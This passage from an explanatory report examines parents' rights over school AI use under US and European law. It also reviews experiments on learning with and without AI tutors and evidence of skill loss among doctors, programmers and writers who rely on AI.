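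Another federal law, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), covers school records for pupils of any age. Parents may inspect their child's records and ask for corrections, and a school ordinarily needs their written consent to disclose them. But the school may share records without consent with a contractor that works under its direct control and does work the school would otherwise do itself. Many AI products fit this exception. FERPA rights pass to the student when she turns 18 or enters college, and families cannot sue to enforce them.

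Schools can rely less on consent under Europe's General Data Protection Regulation. Children can consent for themselves to an online service at 16, though countries may lower the age to 13. But public schools usually have to justify collecting data by their legal duty to teach, because a family can hardly refuse a school freely. In 2019, Sweden's data protection authority fined the municipality of Skellefteå 200,000 kronor after a school tested facial recognition to take attendance for 22 pupils. The families had consented, but the authority held that their consent was invalid because the pupils depended on the school.

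Under the Swedish approach, agreement given under pressure is only acquiescence, so the school must show that it needs the data. The American approach spares teachers from collecting 25 forms for every application, but what counts as consent may come from someone the parents never asked to give it. Korean law requires a guardian's consent for children under 14 when an organisation relies on consent. The publishers told Rest of World that they stored none of the pupils' personal data. Even if that was true, a parent would also have needed to ask what the government kept, because the ministry's plan included a central hub for learning data.

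### What a parent can refuse

American parents may take their child out of public school, a right the Supreme Court recognised in *Pierce v. Society of Sisters* (1925), but they have much less power over the child's schooling while the child is enrolled. Federal appeals courts have generally held that parents cannot dictate what a public school teaches, as in *Fields v. Palmdale School District* (2005).

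| What a parent may want | Position in an American public school |
|---|---|
| To see what the school's records hold about the child | A right under FERPA |
| To stop a company using a young child's data for advertising | The school cannot consent to this for the parent |
| To stop the school sharing records with an AI contractor | No general right if the contractor meets FERPA's conditions |
| To keep the child out of a survey on sensitive subjects such as mental health | Usually a right, under a separate federal law |
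| To have the child do a lesson without AI | Depends on state law and the school, unless the objection is religious |

Some states give parents a general opt-out that could cover AI. Minnesota requires districts to let parents review teaching materials and, if they object to the content, to make reasonable arrangements for alternative instruction, without penalty to the child. This suits a parent who objects to what an AI tutor teaches, but perhaps not one who objects only to screens. Texas lets a parent remove a child temporarily from a class or activity that conflicts with the family's religious or moral beliefs, but not to avoid a test or to miss a subject for a whole semester. That rule suits an objection to one chatbot exercise better than an objection to a tutor that the class uses every day.

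Parents with religious objections have had a stronger argument since June 2025, when the US Supreme Court decided *Mahmoud v. Taylor*. Parents in Montgomery County, Maryland, had objected to primary-school storybooks with gay and transgender characters, and the county had stopped letting them withdraw their children from those lessons. The Court ruled 6–3 for the parents, ordering the schools to give notice and allow opt-outs while the case continued. It held that a school burdens parents' religious freedom if its teaching poses a real threat of undermining the beliefs they want to pass on.

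In December 2025, the Supreme Court told a lower court to reconsider Amish families' challenge to New York's school vaccination rules in light of *Mahmoud*. No prominent decision has yet applied the ruling to AI in the classroom. A parent who worries about screen time, data or lost writing skills could not rely on it, because those objections are not religious. A parent might succeed if a school's chatbot discussed sexuality or the existence of God with her seven-year-old in ways that contradicted the family's faith. But the school would find it hard to give her proper notice, because a teacher cannot check a chatbot's answers in advance as she can a storybook.

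A school district can also restrict AI for everyone. New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest districts in the United States, both moved to restrict generative AI in 2026. Both had changed course on AI before. New York blocked ChatGPT on school networks in January 2023 and reversed the decision that May. Los Angeles launched Ed, a chatbot for pupils and parents, in March 2024, then shelved it within months after the company that built it ran out of money and furloughed most of its staff.

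A restriction protects children whose parents never read the school's letters, and it spares children from sitting in the corridor with a worksheet while their classmates use the tutor. But it also overrides parents who want their children to learn with AI, and those who can afford it will buy it for use at home. An opt-out respects both sets of parents if the school tells them about the tool before their children start using it and has other work ready for children who opt out.

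## Experiments on learning with AI and then without it

A pupil who hands in better work with the help of AI may have learned more, or the AI may have done the work for her. Researchers can find out which by testing her without the AI and comparing her results with those of similar pupils who never had it.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) describe three such experiments, with 1,222 people in the United States recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In the first experiment, everyone worked through 12 fraction problems, from simple sums such as 3/5 + 1/4 to three-step problems. A randomly chosen group also had a chat window with OpenAI's GPT-5. The researchers had given the model each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the result. The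 control group worked alone. The chat window then disappeared without warning, and everyone tried three more problems unaided.

Participants could skip any problem. Their pay did not depend on right answers, and wrong answers carried no penalty, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign that someone had given up. The second experiment repeated the first with some corrections. The third used reading questions from practice materials for the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Participants practiced on five questions and were tested on three.

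| Experiment | People analysed | Solved without AI: AI group | Solved without AI: control group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, corrected design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

In all three experiments, people with GPT-5 did better than the control group during practice and worse afterwards.

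### The flaw in the first experiment

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. To leave out people who could not do basic fractions, Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. But people in the AI group could meet that threshold by copying GPT-5's answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only six of the 191 in the AI group. The AI group therefore kept many of its weakest people, while the control group did not.

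This could explain the whole gap in an extreme case. If none of the 49 excluded people would have solved any of the final problems, including them would bring the averages to about 55% in the AI group and 54% in the control group. Some would surely have solved a few, so AI may still have had an effect, but the first experiment cannot show how large it was.

In the second experiment, everyone first tried three easy problems without AI, and the researchers excluded those who solved none. This time they excluded about 12% of the AI group and 13% of the control group. The control group also had a sidebar, showing worked examples they had already seen, which the researchers removed when they removed the AI. Any disruption from losing part of the screen should therefore have affected both groups.

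With these corrections, the gap fell to six points. It is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.019), but it amounts to about one fewer problem solved for every five or six people. The difference in skipping was not statistically significant. In the reading experiment, which also used a pretest, the gaps in solving and skipping were both larger and significant. However, this experiment was the smallest of the three, and the researchers counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip. The evidence that people solve fewer problems after using AI is therefore better than the evidence that they give up more.

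People in the AI group had not necessarily lost any skill. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, points out that scoring lower than people who practised is different from getting worse. The control group had spent the session practising, and one of the three final fraction problems had also appeared in the practice set. Anyone who copied GPT-5's answer to that problem missed a chance to learn how to solve it. Missed practice could explain the whole six-point gap. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so they don't know whether the gap would have lasted until the next day.

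### Asking for answers or hints

After the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the assistant. The 61% who said they had mainly got answers from it solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, and the 12% who said they had not used it solved 89%.

These figures do not show that taking answers caused the lower scores, because people chose how to use the assistant. The 37 non-users and the control group both worked without AI, yet the non-users solved 89% of the final problems and the control group 77%. AI use cannot explain that difference. People who ignore an assistant that the instructions encourage them to use may be better at fractions or more interested in them. Likewise, those who took answers may have been weaker or less interested from the start. The groups had similar pretest scores, but the pretest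 had only three easy problems, so it could not measure ability well.

Researchers have to assign the form of AI use at random to test whether it matters. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) did this with nearly a thousand high-school pupils in Turkey, in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. Some classes practised mathematics with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which was instructed to give teacher-designed hints and withhold direct answers. Both tools ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, and a control group had no AI. The sessions covered about 15% of the curriculum in each of three grades, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

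During practice, pupils using GPT Base scored 48% higher than the control group, and those using GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. In a later exam without AI, pupils who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than the control group, and those who had used GPT Tutor scored about the same as it. The loss with GPT Base was 0.19 standard deviations, which would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The trial is good evidence that a tutor which withholds answers does less harm than a plain chatbot. But GPT Tutor did not help pupils learn more than they would have without AI, so a school that judged it by practice marks would have greatly overestimated its benefit.

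### What people remember later

Most of these tests came soon after practice. In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, Barcaui (2025) randomly assigned 120 undergraduates in Brazil to study artificial intelligence with ChatGPT or by traditional methods. He gave them a surprise test 45 days later, according to ScienceAlert's *Study Finds ChatGPT May Help You Learn Faster, But There's a Catch*. The ChatGPT group scored an average of 5.75 out of 10, and the others averaged 6.85. The trial was small, but the delay makes it harder to attribute the gap to a brief loss of motivation when students lose access to ChatGPT.

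*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports an experiment with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. A randomly chosen group could use AI and had a ChatGPT account open, running GPT-4o. In a test without AI immediately afterwards, the control group answered 56.3% of the questions correctly on average, and the AI group scored 7.2 percentage points higher. A week later, the AI group was still 3.9 points ahead.

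More students in the AI group broke the rules of the first test, and excluding those who admitted it reduces the gain from 0.28 standard deviations to 0.15. Nobody broke the rules in the second test, but its result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068). Still, the trial provides no evidence that access to an ordinary chatbot harmed these students on average.

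One possible reason is time. Both groups at Middlebury spent about the same time on the task, but the group with AI spent more of it reading and searching and less writing. Outside a laboratory, people who finish early can stop. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), which analyses millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform, links generative AI to less time spent on mathematics problems and less knowledge gained from them.

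Contractor and Reyes also read the students' conversations with ChatGPT. Most users asked it to explain things, and they were still ahead of the control group a week later. The few who had it do their work handed in much better essays but had lost that advantage a week later. The students had chosen how to use AI, as in Liu and colleagues' second experiment, and the group that had it do their work was too small to support any firm conclusion.

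The better evidence comes from six experiments, identified by Contractor and Reyes, in which researchers randomly steered learners towards particular uses of the same tool. In four of them, including the Turkish trial, steering learners to do more of the thinking raised their later scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In the other two it did not. At the University of Nottingham, written advice on how to learn with ChatGPT led students to paste in fewer questions but did not improve their marks in an Esperanto exam. How people use AI therefore seems to matter, but telling them to use it well does not reliably make them learn more.

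### Paying for help with logic puzzles

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, varied the penalty for requesting help rather than the kind of help. They gave 124 American adults with university degrees puzzles that involved putting six objects in order by following five rules. Participants worked alone, then for 20 minutes with or without help, then alone again. The "AI" was a simulation that revealed the correct position of one randomly chosen object on request. Participants earned a point for each solved puzzle and lost 0.1 points per request in one group and 0.18 in another. A third group had no AI.

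All three groups got faster with practice. The number of objects placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 in the group without AI, 1.66 in the group that paid more for it and 1.32 in the group that paid less. This order fits the idea that cheap help weakens learning, but the statistical evidence is weak. Wu and colleagues report that the difference between the group without AI and the group that paid less was significant only by a lenient test, and all three groups were equally accurate at the end. However, the group that paid less took longer on each puzzle, averaging 112 seconds compared with 92 for the group without AI.

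The clearest pattern was that people who spent more of their time working alone before asking for help improved more. After Wu and colleagues accounted for that effort and for initial ability, the number of requests for help had no apparent relationship with improvement. This is a correlation, and persistent people may improve more for other reasons. The result still matters for usage targets, because a manager or teacher who counted requests would have found out almost nothing about who was learning.

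### Tutors that improved learning

The best-known positive result comes from a crossover trial with 194 first-year physics students at Harvard University (Kestin et al., 2025). Each student took one lesson at home with an AI tutor and another in an active-learning class, in which students solve problems together instead of listening to a lecture. The tutor's designers built it on GPT-4 and gave it structured material and instructions on how to teach. Students learned more in less time with the tutor than in the class.

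That is a demanding comparison, since active learning is itself a good way to teach. But *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) warns that such a short trial cannot show what students remember long term or how they would do over a whole semester. The students were also capable and motivated, and their tutor was very different from a general chatbot with an empty text box.

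Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial in Sierra Leone that lasted most of a term and enrolled 1,763 pupils from 48 mathematics classes in 12 schools. In each school and grade, half of the classes used Guided Learning, a mode of Google's Gemini chatbot designed for teaching. The researchers told the teachers of these classes to use it in half of all mathematics lessons for eight weeks, or 12 hours in total. Pupils worked in pairs on tablets or computers, and the teacher introduced each lesson and led a discussion afterwards. The classes began with Gemini 2.5 Pro and moved to Gemini 3.0 Pro when Google released it in November 2025.

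The classes with Gemini gained 0.258 standard deviations more than the others on a final test, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 60th. The true gain could be from negligible to nearly twice as large. Google was testing its own product, which is a reason for caution, though it published its plan in advance and hired an outside firm to write and run the tests. The other classes had no tablets and continued with standard lessons, so some of the gain may have come from working in pairs or having a new device.

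The pupils sought direct answers in only 5% of their conversations with Gemini, and it gave direct solutions in about 2% of its messages. However, the stronger pupils gained most. By the researchers' estimates, a pupil who started one standard deviation below average gained only about 0.06 standard deviations. Requiring the whole class to use AI may therefore do little for the pupils who most need help.

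In Nigeria, De Simone and colleagues (2025) found similar benefits among 759 secondary-school pupils who practised English after school with Microsoft Copilot and a teacher's guidance. They scored 0.24 standard deviations higher in English than pupils without the programme, and 0.21 higher on their school's ordinary end-of-term exam.

Contractor and Reyes calculate an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations across 14 randomised trials that tested students without AI. Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues (2026) find a larger gain for mathematics in *LLAMA LIMA*, a review they update every two months. The November version covers 37 studies and 6,061 people, with an average gain of 0.52. Many of those studies did not assign people at random, and the average was 0.35 in the 12 that randomly assigned individuals.

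The figure also combines uses with very different effects. Strohmaier and colleagues found a gain of 0.68 where AI supplemented a teacher and 0.09 where it replaced one, though only four studies tested replacement. They found no clear advantage for tools modified to teach better, so the Turkish result looks less general. Such averages can also be unreliable. In April 2026, a journal retracted one of the most cited reviews to find large benefits from ChatGPT, because of discrepancies in its analysis.

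### When pupils use AI as they like

The longest record of pupils using AI comes from a county in central China, and its findings are much worse. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 secondary-school pupils for up to 30 months. The pupils chose their own tools, mostly Chinese chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek. They also chose when to start, so the researchers compared changes in AI users' results with changes among pupils who never used AI, much as in the MedTech study.

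Within about six months, the pupils who started using AI scored 18% higher on homework and finished each assignment in 45 minutes instead of 64. But their marks in monthly exams, taken without AI, fell by 20%. For pupils who had used AI for at least two years, the estimated losses on high school and university entrance exams were about as large. The losses were mainly among the four in five users whose quick, high-scoring homework suggested that AI had done it. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users lost little.

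The 20% drop in monthly marks is hard to accept at face value because it equals 1.4 standard deviations. Strömberg and colleagues compare it with the 17% loss in Turkey, but that loss was only 0.19 standard deviations because the Turkish pupils' scores were much more spread out. Part of the difference is due to averaging the Chinese marks across seven to nine subjects, which narrows the spread between pupils. Within single subjects, the Chinese effect is about half as large, but still several times the Turkish one.

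Some pupils may also have turned to AI because they were losing interest in school, in which case their marks would have dropped anyway. Strömberg and colleagues reply that such sudden falls almost never happened among pupils who were not using AI, and that the two groups had nearly identical marks beforehand. These are good replies, but the pupils reported their own starting dates, sometimes years later, so the direction of the result is more believable than its size.

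In the Sierra Leone and Nigeria trials, a teacher directed how pupils used AI, while the Chinese pupils mostly used it at home for homework. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* warns that the losses from such unsupervised use could far outweigh the gains from the bank's own controlled programmes. The same child can experience both effects if she works through a problem with a tutor at school and copies an essay from a chatbot that evening.

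### Access and compulsion

Almost all of these trials randomly assigned access to AI, but none randomly assigned a requirement to use it. At Middlebury, about 30% of the students who were allowed to use AI did not, although the account was already open on their screens. Contractor and Reyes estimate that using AI raised first-test scores by 10.4 points, but that estimate applies to students who used it because they were allowed to. It does not measure how using AI would have affected the other 30%, whom a mandate would affect most. Contractor and Reyes write that institutions "cannot force students to use it". They are right that nobody can make a student engage with a chatbot, but a university can withhold a degree from a student who does not.

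Liu and colleagues came a little closer to requiring AI use. They encouraged people in the AI group to use the assistant, and most did. But nothing happened to those who refused, and anyone could leave the study without penalty.

The Sierra Leone trial comes closest to a mandate, because the teachers had instructions and a pupil could hardly avoid a lesson her whole class was taking. But the researchers had obtained consent from parents and teachers and agreement from the pupils, so families with strong objections could have stayed out. The report also does not separate reluctant pupils from willing ones. Its results therefore support planned lessons with AI for pupils who agree to them, whereas the Korean textbooks have no such support. The results do not show how such lessons affect a child who objects.

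A student required to use AI might do the least that the rule allows, pasting in the question and copying the answer, and so learn less than she would have without AI. She might do the work herself first and then send a query for the record, which would waste a minute but probably do little harm. Or she might find that the tool explains fractions better than her teacher does. The trials don't show which response is most common.

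Some reluctance and some enthusiasm about AI rest on mistaken expectations. After the second test at Middlebury, students who had not been allowed to use AI guessed that it would have raised their scores by 25.5 percentage points, more than six times the actual effect. Those who had been allowed to use it guessed 3.0 points, which was close to the actual effect. This supports the argument that students judge AI better once they have tried it, apparently even for a single 35-minute session. It also suggests that students who agree to an AI course without having used AI for study may expect far too much from it.

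Researchers can at least randomise small requirements. Trattner describes an experiment by Liao and Sundar (2026) in which some people had to check a misleading chatbot's claims, while others could choose whether to. Liao and Sundar measured how much people trusted the chatbot, not what they could do later without it. To test mandates more fully, researchers would first ask pupils how willing they were to use AI, then randomly assign them to no AI, optional AI or required AI, and test them all without it some weeks later. This would provide the missing comparison between reluctant pupils who had to use AI and those who could choose.

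Ethics rules would let participants withdraw even from that experiment, so its requirement would be much milder than one enforced by a fine or by withholding a degree. The best opportunity may come from institutions that are imposing mandates anyway. If a university introduced a requirement in some departments a year before others, and tested everyone without AI, researchers could study it as they studied MedTech's branches.

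The trials so far offer better guidance on what kind of AI use to require than on whether to require it. In Sierra Leone, each extra hour with AI was associated with a slightly larger gain, and Strohmaier and colleagues found larger effects in longer programmes. But teachers or researchers had planned much of that time. A target that counts queries leaves the planning to users and, as at MedTech, encourages them to make the quickest kind of query.

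Suppose two pupils each have 12 fraction problems to do. One types "answer?" to an AI 12 times, and the other works alone except for asking it for two hints. The first pupil would score six times higher on a usage count, although the second has probably learned more. A school or employer that wants people to learn would do better to set a target for unassisted performance and let each person decide how much AI to use to reach it.

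## Skill loss among doctors and programmers who use AI

An experienced doctor who relies on AI may lose a skill, while a programmer who relies on it from the start may never gain one. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes skill loss as the result of many acts of delegation, each of which may be reasonable. Loss is easier to notice because the doctor has earlier results to compare with her current ones, and the programmer does not. The doctor can also, in principle, recover the skill by practising again.

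### Polish doctors before and after AI

The best-known evidence of loss comes from colonoscopy. A doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find and remove adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The AI marked suspected polyps on the doctor's screen. As part of a larger trial, it switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the same doctors still did many colonoscopies without it.

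The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the introduction and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The confidence interval for this six-point fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the doctors had got worse, they were missing adenomas in about one in five patients in whom they would once have found them.

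The Polish study had no comparison group of similar doctors who never got AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. At MedTech, the branches that kept the old target showed roughly what would have happened anyway. One large change in Poland was the suspension of the country's colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 diagnostic colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first.

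The detection rate would have fallen without any change in skill if the later patients had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, and the fall remained. But they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy, so they could not fully account for differences between the two groups. They also had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what doctors find. Zhou (2025) adds in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that it is unclear whether the trial had randomly assigned all the later patients to colonoscopy without AI.

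Rates fell most, by about 8 and 12 points, in the two centres where they had started highest. An unusually good three months tends to be followed by a more ordinary three, so some of the fall may have been a return to normal.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also objects that neither the number of adenomas per colonoscopy nor the number of advanced adenomas fell significantly. The first point is weak. Adenomas per colonoscopy fell about 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43, which matches the fall in the detection rate, although the result narrowly missed statistical significance. The second point is more reassuring, because doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, just as often as before.

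Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may have become less attentive rather than less skilled. They had decades of experience and still did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI in the second period, so they are unlikely to have forgotten how to spot a polyp within three months. Marcin Romańczyk, who helped lead the study, was surprised by the results and suspected that over-reliance was partly to blame (Rogelberg, 2025). In an earlier experiment, doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when they had AI. A doctor used to waiting for the AI to mark a polyp might search less actively when it is off. That would harm patients as much as a loss of skill, but it would probably be easier to reverse.

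In their letter to the journal, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". They argue that if AI reliably watches for polyps, doctors can pay more attention to exposing the whole lining of the bowel and deciding what to do about each growth. That is possible, but the Polish researchers did not measure whether doctors improved at either. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues called their study hypothesis-generating and asked for proper trials.

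### A Norwegian trial that found no loss

The main follow-up so far is a Norwegian trial by Pedersen, Yuichi Mori and colleagues (2026), *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Mori also co-wrote the Polish study. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies at three clinics. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

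| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI. Once it was gone, they did about as well as they had at first, after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed at any stage.

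This is moderately good evidence against lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall of up to about five points, nearly as large as the Polish one. Those doctors also gained nothing from the AI, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have disliked it, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose skill. The inexperienced doctors might normally have improved over the roughly 17 months between the first and last stages, so ending up where they started could mean they learned less than usual. Three of them also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last stage.

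The two studies may both be right. When the Polish doctors did worse without AI, they were still using it on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may fade after doctors stop using AI. Staff who are required to use AI keep using it, so they are in much the same position as the Polish doctors.

Other research is inconclusive. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection without AI did not decline, though their growing experience could have hidden a loss. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review published in October 2026, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one. The evidence from aviation is older and stronger. Trattner cites research showing that pilots in automated cockpits got worse at skills they rarely practised,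 especially mental ones such as navigating and recalling procedures.

### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether AI stops people from learning a new skill. They recruited 52 programmers, most with at least four years' experience, who regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code that helps a program do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, such as writing a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run. A randomly chosen half could use a chat assistant running on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the whole solution. Everyone could search the web during the tasks, and everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

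The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap Shen and Tamkin put at 17%. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations, enough to move a programmer from the 50th percentile to about the 23rd. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. People without AI had typically run into three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group, and Shen and Tamkin think fixing those errors taught them how Trio works.

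The AI group did not gain much speed in return. The difference in average time between the groups was not statistically significant, although everyone in the AI group finished both tasks and four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time. Some people in the AI group spent up to 11 minutes working out what to ask the assistant.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users into six patterns:

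| How they used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started with a question or two, then let AI take over | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
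| Repeatedly asked AI to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

People who asked for explanations did far better on the quiz than those who asked only for code or fixes. But the groups were tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may have been more interested in Trio. Typing the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference to scores, which suggests that effort helps only if it involves thinking.

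The experiment lasted about an hour, and no participant needed Trio for a job. Shen and Tamkin told everyone to finish as fast as possible, which probably encouraged copying. But many workplaces do the same, and Shen and Tamkin warn that junior staff under pressure may finish tasks quickly at the expense of learning. Tamkin works for Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools, so the company had no commercial reason to want this result. Agents that do much more of the work themselves have since replaced chat assistants. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further but did not test any.

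AI can also help people acquire skills. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better colonoscopies on their own than those who had trained without it, though the study had only six doctors. When AI marks a polyp, the trainee still has to look at it and decide what it is, and so can learn from each mark. A programmer who gets a finished program from a chatbot learns nothing from it without reading it. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) reports that 37% of 331 Microsoft developers described taking on work they could not have done before AI, and that many had learned new skills with it. These findings rely on the developers' own accounts, and people sometimes misjudge what they could do alone.

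### Confidence and meaning

Pasting in AI's answers can also make people's work feel less meaningful. Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* describes an experiment in which the university's Yidan Yin and her colleagues gave about 270 professionals in human resources, communications and management a writing task like those in their jobs. Some wrote unaided, some worked on their own ideas with AI, and some copied and pasted its answers. Then everyone did a second task without AI.

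People who pasted felt nearly 20% less ownership of the result than people who wrote unaided. They were also nearly 10% less confident that they could do such a task without AI, and found the work nearly 10% less meaningful. Their confidence and sense of meaning stayed lower after the second task. People who had worked with AI on their own ideas felt much the same as those who had written unaided.

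Pasting also raised enjoyment of the first task and satisfaction with the result by up to 29%, but on the second task people who had pasted were 21% less satisfied with their work than people who had written unaided both times. An employer that surveyed staff soon after introducing AI might therefore find them happy with it even as they became reluctant to write anything themselves.

Yin concludes that these losses are not easily undone, but the experiment took only 20 to 30 minutes, so it cannot show whether they last until the next day. It also measured confidence rather than ability. Some of the lower confidence may be accurate, if people had just seen AI write better than they could.

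### If AI is always available

The main reply to this evidence is that unaided skill no longer matters. A programmer who will have AI for the rest of her career loses little by being unable to work without it, just as few people suffer from being slow at long division. Van de Sande and colleagues make a similar comparison with calculators and autopilots. On this view, employers should ask only how well people work with AI.

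The reply assumes that a person with AI does at least as well as the person did before it. The Polish figures do not show this. With AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before the centres introduced it. The difference was not statistically significant and has the same possible explanations as the fall in unaided detection. Zhou cites more encouraging results from a review of 44 randomised trials, in which doctors with AI found adenomas in 44.7% of patients, compared with 36.7% for doctors without it. Budzyń and colleagues suspect the gap in such trials arises partly because doctors in the comparison groups had got worse after using AI. Zhou thinks this is hard to establish without examining how each trial worked.

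Outages are a weaker objection to the reply than they first appear. Most office work can wait if an AI service fails for an hour. Some work can't, such as finishing a colonoscopy or repairing a payment system that customers depend on, but an organisation can prepare for those cases by making sure that some of its staff, not necessarily all, can work unaided.

The need to check AI's work is a better objection. In its own summary of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, Anthropic writes that people will still need the skills to catch errors and oversee AI where the stakes are high. Finding errors was the skill that suffered most in that experiment. A second AI can do some of the checking, and a person may add little when code has good automatic tests. But Choudhuri concludes that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work. Colonoscopy software can mark only what the camera shows.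 In another letter to the journal, the Israeli gastroenterologists Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov pointed out that current devices do not warn doctors who leave part of the bowel unexposed or withdraw the camera too quickly. A professional who is legally responsible for checking AI's output needs enough skill to do it.

Even if AI is widely available, a worker's next employer may not use or allow it. Zhou's own unit at Stanford tried AI for colonoscopy for three months, saw no significant improvement and stopped using it. A doctor who had come to depend on such a system would have to work without it there. The same could happen to a programmer who moves to a bank that bans outside AI tools, or to anyone whose next employer tests applicants without AI.

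The training of juniors is the most serious problem for the reply. Today's experts learned before they had AI, so they can delegate and still recognise a bad answer. Someone who delegates from her first week may never learn to recognise one, and in 20 years there may be few people left who can teach her successors. Most of the junior developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) said that learning with AI was shallower than learning by reading, research, and trial and error. In 12 of 13 accounts, developers said they no longer asked senior colleagues how to implement something or which library to choose. Seniors are interrupted less as a result, but they also lose a way of noticing what a junior has misunderstood.

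The reply works best for skills that people need only to produce something others can easily check. A marketing assistant who forgets how to format a spreadsheet by hand has lost very little. The reply works badly for a surgeon or a security engineer. For a beginner in almost any job, whether it works depends on which parts of the work she will later have to judge.

### Who pays for a lost skill

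Suppose a copywriter works for three years at an agency that requires her to draft everything with AI. The agency gets more copy each week. If she then moves to a magazine that wants writers who can work unaided, she may write slowly and badly. She could fail her trial period or earn a lower salary because of a requirement that benefited the agency.

The economist Gary Becker showed that employers have little reason to pay for training that workers can take to a competitor. Employers likewise have little reason to prevent skill loss that will show up only after the worker has left. They have more reason to protect skills they will need themselves, such as the ability to check AI's output, but a manager who has to meet this quarter's targets may overlook even those.

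The copywriter could ask for higher pay to cover the risk, but neither she nor the agency knows how large it is. She may not notice the loss as it happens. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026) warns that working through AI can give professionals a false impression of practice, because they keep repeating a task they may no longer be able to do alone. If she later complained, she would struggle to prove that the agency's rule caused the loss unless someone had tested her skills when she joined.

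The writer's responsibility for losing her skill depends partly on whether she had a choice. If she could have written some drafts herself but always used AI because it was quicker, the loss is largely her own doing. If the agency penalised her for unaided drafts, it took away the practice that would have maintained her skill, and it should pay for at least part of her retraining. The agency can fairly point out that she also learned to work with AI, which many other employers want. That may outweigh the loss for some people, but not for a writer whose next job depends on the skill she lost.

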